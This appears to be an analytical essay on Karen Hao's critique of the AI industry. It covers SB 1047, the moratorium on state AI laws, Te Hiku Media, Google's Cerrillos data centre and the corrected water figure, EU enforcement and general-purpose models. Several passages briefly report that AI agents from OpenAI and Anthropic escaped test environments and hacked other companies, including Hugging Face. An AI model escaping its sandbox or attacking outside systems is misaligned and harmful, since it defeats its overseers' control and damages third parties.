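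But the problems with a patchwork of state laws are a reason for Congress to pass a national law, and only a weak reason to stop states from acting until it does. The senators in 2023 repeatedly regretted their failure to regulate social media. Relying on company expertise has drawbacks too. Altman said in 2025 that the industry should work out its own standards, which a government body could then adopt. A year earlier, Myers West had argued in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that companies were already creating their own forums for setting standards, and that these became the real centre of AI governance where governments failed to coordinate.

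### Catastrophic risk and SB 1047

People who want laws against catastrophic risk object to the idea that such risks are the industry's preferred subject. They say the danger is real, and that companies have fought laws designed to reduce it. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, test for catastrophic harms and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that it could slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. (Cruz told the 2025 hearing that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", which is wrong.)

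Hao's account can explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, since a company may talk about future dangers while regulation is a distant prospect and then oppose a bill that would restrict it. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were similarly sceptical about companies that call for regulation. But if catastrophic risk were mainly a convenient distraction, OpenAI would have had less reason to resist a bill that dealt almost entirely with such risk. Its opposition suggests that rules on future dangers can threaten a company's interests as much as rules on copyright.

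In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked another company. Hao had paraphrased Altman's 2023 warning about escaping systems with the words "That hasn't happened yet". Something close to what he warned about has now happened, so treating the danger itself as a diversion is no longer reasonable. Talk of future risks may still have taken time and attention from workers and artists, but the transcript of the 2023 hearing shows little sign that it did so there. The incident is more awkward for Altman's later position, because the tests he recommended in 2023 were meant to catch this kind of behaviour before release, and by 2025 he opposed making release depend on government approval.

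### The defeat of the moratorium and the fight over pre-emption

thezvi had expected the moratorium to fail under the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions without a real effect on the budget out of budget bills in the Senate. Cruz got around the rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money. It failed for political reasons instead. Blackburn, who had questioned Altman about musicians' rights in 2023, negotiated a shorter version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and led the effort to remove the provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. Whatever influence the companies had on the House text, it was not enough to win a second senator's vote.

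The campaign for pre-emption continued later that year, when Republican leaders tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so broad and lasting pre-emption would still require an act of Congress.

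Election spending has grown as well. Only four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence. One of them cited a 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and campaigns for a single national framework. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry now funds campaigns on both sides of the question, so it is less united on regulation than Hao's account sometimes implies.

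## Who should govern AI

Hao used to say that federal regulation was the way to fix AI. In May 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, she told Hendrix that this was no longer the answer. She saw "a crisis of leadership at the top" and wanted people to build coalitions from below that would put pressure on companies immediately and help better leaders emerge later.

### Pressure along the supply chain

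Hao's plan starts from what AI companies need: data, labour, land, water and energy to build their models, and access to places such as schools and hospitals to sell them. She calls each of these a site of contestation, where the people concerned can refuse or bargain. She told Democracy Now! that companies have persuaded the public that these resources already belong to Silicon Valley, when the land belongs to communities and the schools belong to students and teachers. In her view, if enough people hold out, companies will have to build AI differently.

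Some people already influence how AI is governed. Artists and writers have sued over training data, and Hollywood's writers went on a long strike. Some artists alter their images before posting them so that models trained on them perform worse. Other workers have less bargaining power. Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan contractor, read sexual content for an OpenAI safety filter under a quota of 15,000 items a month. Hao says the work paid $2 an hour. One worker in that position can achieve little by refusing. Hao told Hendrix that she did not have specific recommendations for every site.

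In June 2025 Democracy Now! asked Hao which country was pioneering democratic control of AI, and she could not name one. She described the EU's AI Act as a framework for governing how organisations deploy AI. She thought democratic governance also requires democratic development, which gives people a say over the data, land and water that go into a system, and she did not think any country was really doing that.

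### What Hao still expects of governments

By 2026 Hao defined AI governance more broadly. In her interview with Giussani she included stronger labour rights and protection of civil society in it, and she wanted students, teachers and health workers to help decide how AI is used. She also wanted public money for researchers and entrepreneurs, as long as the rest of society had a say, and she asked governments to help create markets for alternatives to today's products. Her model was the clothing industry, where organising by consumers and workers, regulation and public anger together gave shoppers some better options.

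Hao gave her advice on funding in a discussion of Europe, which she called one of the last bastions of democracy. It seems to conflict with her remark in the same interview that accountability "has to come from the people", but there she was talking about the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. She trusts neither to hold itself or the other to account.

Her book also relies on the state. *Too early to tell*, by the Hungarian sociologist Tibor Dessewffy, lists the book's remedies, which include labour protections, updated copyright law, disclosure of training data and consumer-protection rules for AI products. Most of these need legislation. Hao seems to have changed her mind much more about who will act first than about what the law should say. OpenAI's concessions in 2025 followed the order she recommends, with campaigners petitioning the attorneys general, who then used their legal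 powers. She says less about what happens when communities disagree, for example when one town wants a data centre that its neighbours oppose.

### Te Hiku Media

Hao's main example of democratic development is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand. She wrote about the station in the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Under colonial rule, schools punished children for speaking te reo, the Māori language, and the share of Māori who spoke it eventually fell from 90 percent to 12 percent. Te Hiku wanted to publish interviews with elderly native speakers, along with transcripts that learners could click for definitions. Too few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the audio, so the station decided to build speech recognition.

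A speech recognition model learns from audio paired with text, and Te Hiku had few such pairs. So its staff wrote sentences covering the full range of sounds in te reo and asked people to read them aloud, which even beginners could do. They contacted every Māori group they could find and offered $5,000 to the one that sent in the most recordings. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. The station promised contributors that they would still own their audio and that it would act only as a guardian. It used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the adapted model was 86 percent accurate.

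Hao told Democracy Now! that Te Hiku first asked the community whether it wanted the tool, and collected data only after it said yes. Her 2022 report does not describe that step. She wrote that local tribes let the station put its archive online, and that three of the station's leaders devised the recording project. The evidence that people consented to the use of their voices is therefore better than the evidence that they jointly decided to build the model.

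Other communities may find the project hard to copy. Te reo resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, which made it easier to reuse existing technology. Jason Edward Lewis of the Indigenous AI Network also told Hao that most other communities are too small. Sharing data can help, as when a researcher in the Cook Islands built on the te reo data and reached roughly 70 percent accuracy for a related language with only tens of hours of audio. Te Hiku also wrote a licence that requires users of its data to pass any benefits back to Māori, but by 2022 no other organisation had used it, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it.

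### Google's data centre in Cerrillos

Unlike Te Hiku, which could build its own system, the residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, were trying to stop a Google data centre. In February 2020 Google won environmental approval for the $200 million project, which it planned to cool with up to 169 litres of groundwater a second during a historic drought. Hao told Hendrix that residents had to make enough noise to get the attention of Google's headquarters in California, which then sent people who spoke only English.

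Fourteen residents and the municipality challenged the approval in court, according to Climate Case Chart. The municipality and 13 of the residents later withdrew, leaving one woman to pursue the case, Roa Núñez (2026) reported in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*. In February 2024 the court partly annulled the approval because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September Google gave up its original design and announced that "a new process will start from scratch," according to CBS News.

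Google proposed switching its data center in Chile from water to air cooling while the case was still under way, so the residents' campaign probably had more to do with the change than the ruling did. Belaich (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, presents the change as a response to the ruling and says the victory has become an example for communities abroad.

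The court had ruled that the project could not go ahead without a new assessment, but Google never had to complete one. In January 2026 the government of President Gabriel Boric published a decree that raised the amount of diesel a site could store without an assessment from 80 tonnes to 1,000 and exempted power lines of up to two kilometres. Google returned in June with a plan to store about 696 tonnes of diesel and build a 400-metre line. In October the environmental agency ruled that the project needed no assessment, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026). The site's 44 diesel generators have a combined capacity of 120 megawatts. Power stations above 3 megawatts need an assessment, but the agency exempted the generators because they are only for backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo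 data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

In August campaigners had asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They pointed out in their letter that the decree raised the limits for storing fuel, but not for producing or disposing of it, and data centres only store it. They also objected that Google's application went through a procedure with no public participation. In November they asked the regional government to pay for an independent study of the project's effects, including noise, heat and electricity use, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

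The residents protected the aquifer from Google's cooling system, but they lost the public assessment of everything else. In May 2026, a court dismissed a challenge to a $4 billion Amazon complex elsewhere near Santiago, Freiberger reported in *Amazon’s $4B Chile Data Center Goes Ahead, Residents Lose Environmental Court Challenge*. Chile has 36 data centres in operation and another 34 planned.

### The correction to the water figure

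Hao's book originally said that the Google data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population of Cerrillos. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned the number, and Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December. She had relied on a Chilean government document that labelled residents' water use as litres when the figures were in cubic metres, so the comparison was wrong by a factor of 1,000. As labelled, the figures meant that each of the roughly 88,000 residents used about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass, when the real figure is about 159 litres. Hao took responsibility for not checking whether the number was plausible.

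In the corrected sentence, Hao writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". At 169 litres a second, it would use 5.33 billion litres a year, compared with the 5.10 billion that residents used in 2019. Critics object that 169 litres a second was only the maximum Google could draw. Hao kept the figure because there is no scientific consensus on how far to discount such a maximum, and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain.

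Semafor reported a lower figure from Google, 7.6 million litres a day. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* gives the lowest estimate and puts the data centre's share of the municipal water system at 3 percent.

| Source of the figure | Data centre's water use compared with residents' |
|---|---|
| Hao's book before the correction | More than 1,000 times |
| Hao's correction, using the permitted maximum | 1.045 times |
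| Google's daily figure, from Semafor | About 0.54 times |
| Masley's estimate | About 0.22 times |
| The 2026 design | No water for cooling |

The correction removes the claim that the data centre would have used vastly more water than the town. It does not affect the court's ruling, which concerned climate change and the aquifer, or Hao's view that residents should decide what happens to their water. But people who bargain over a resource need to know how much they are giving up, and a figure a thousand times too high would mislead them. Hao had repeated the figure to Hendrix when she used Chile to show how exploitative AI companies can be.

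Even the lower estimates could matter in a dry place. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told a WIRED reporter that data centres' water use was not a national crisis in the United States, but would be "a big problem" in areas already short of water. Cooling with less water generally takes more electricity, according to the same article (republished in Undark, 2025), so the new design in Cerrillos may save water by using more electricity.

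### Dessewffy's criticism

Dessewffy agrees with many of Hao's aims but considers her proposals "less a concrete program of action than a moral compass". He argues that independent research will stay marginal while companies hold most of the data and computing power. He also thinks most people see AI as a convenience, not a political issue. If AI companies are as powerful as Hao's comparison with empires implies, that power would help them resist her reforms.

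Te Hiku is good evidence against the point about apathy, because thousands of people took part once the project concerned their own language. Cerrillos is harder to interpret. All but one of the residents dropped the case, but by then Google had offered to stop using water for cooling, so they may have been satisfied rather than indifferent. Dessewffy's argument about scale is stronger. Te Hiku did not need to compete with ChatGPT to help people learn te reo, but Hao wants the whole industry to change direction, and one successful local project does little to change it.

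### Regulation by states

Unlike a town or a union, a government can force a company to submit a model to inspection. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hao described the AI Act to Democracy Now! before these powers took effect. The powers involve regulators more closely in AI development, but do not give a say to the people whose data a company used.

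The Commission may soon use them. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

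On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between governments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will pursue the compact as president of the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could cover the countries where the leading developers are based. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain will be asking other countries for commitments it has not yet put into its own law.

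The decree in Chile is a reason to be cautious about relying on states. After a resident won an assessment of the project in court, an elected government changed the rules, and the project no longer needed one.

### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which it offers to build AI infrastructure and services for governments and help local start-ups. It describes this as spreading "democratic AI" before China can spread an authoritarian version. A country without an AI industry might have good reasons to accept. Its courts and regulators would have more control over a data centre on its own territory than over one abroad, and an elected government, unlike a protest group, has a mandate to negotiate.

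In her interview with Hendrix, Hao replied, "What democratic AI?" She says that companies do not ask the public which data they may use or where they may build. Her example was Meta, which arrived in New Mexico under the name Greater Kudu LLC and told residents who it was only after closing the deal. She also warned that countries cannot easily undo their dependence on OpenAI once the data centres are built.

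Her examples show a lack of public consultation, but not that an elected government's consent is irrelevant. The label is harder to defend when the partner is not a democracy. In the same month, OpenAI made a deal for data centres in Abu Dhabi, whose rulers are not elected.

### Local refusal and cross-border effects

Refusal works best when the people who could be harmed also control something the company needs. An OpenAI employee told Hao that "we're running out of land and power", so refusals in many places could put real pressure on the company. But Hao says OpenAI went to the Middle East because of the same shortage. A company that fails to get a site in one country can build in another, and people in both countries can then use the model.

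Some dangers have little to do with local resources. Residents bargaining over water could not have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face in July 2026. Preventing something like that takes testing and someone with the authority to halt the work. The OpenAI Foundation can block OpenAI's releases, but not other companies'.

Labour is the main exception, because a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. In November 2023, however, OpenAI's employees used this leverage against the board that was supposed to protect the public. Hao identifies people who can put pressure on a company, but they will not always want what the public needs.

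Local refusal can therefore protect an aquifer or keep a product out of a school, but it cannot set safety rules for a model that people use worldwide. Setting those rules would require governments acting together, or a regulator with a market as large as the EU's. Hao's 2026 position allows for this, although her statement a year earlier that "we cannot rely on any kind of top-down leadership" does not.

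### Task-specific and general-purpose models

Hao's programme would be easier to carry out if society could get AI's benefits without enormous general-purpose models. She argued in a March 2026 talk, which MIT News covered in *What's the right path for AI?*, that "this scale is unnecessary". She compared the term "artificial intelligence" to "transportation", which could mean a bicycle or a rocket, and said people should choose which kinds they want more of. She prefers task-specific models trained on selected data.

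Her best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from protein data rather than the whole internet, and it helped its developers win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The problem suited this approach because the question was precise and laboratories had already worked out the shapes of many proteins, so the model had correct answers to learn from.

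An unsolved mathematics problem has no known answer for an AI to learn from. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. *The Mathocalypse* by Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes both results. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. According to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and did not need to build a separate model for each.

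These proofs are strong evidence against Hao's claim that AI's benefits do not require general-purpose models. Her separate claim that these benefits do not require so much computing power has better support. She told Democracy Now! that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent around $6 million training a model that matched far more expensive American models. That figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's model is also general-purpose, so it does not show that people can do without such models.

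Te Hiku's model was cheap partly because Te Hiku started from a model Mozilla had already trained. For a small language, adapting an existing model may still be the best use of limited money, and advances in mathematics do not change that. Governments could fund more such projects, as Hao suggests, but they would still need rules for the general-purpose models that companies keep building.
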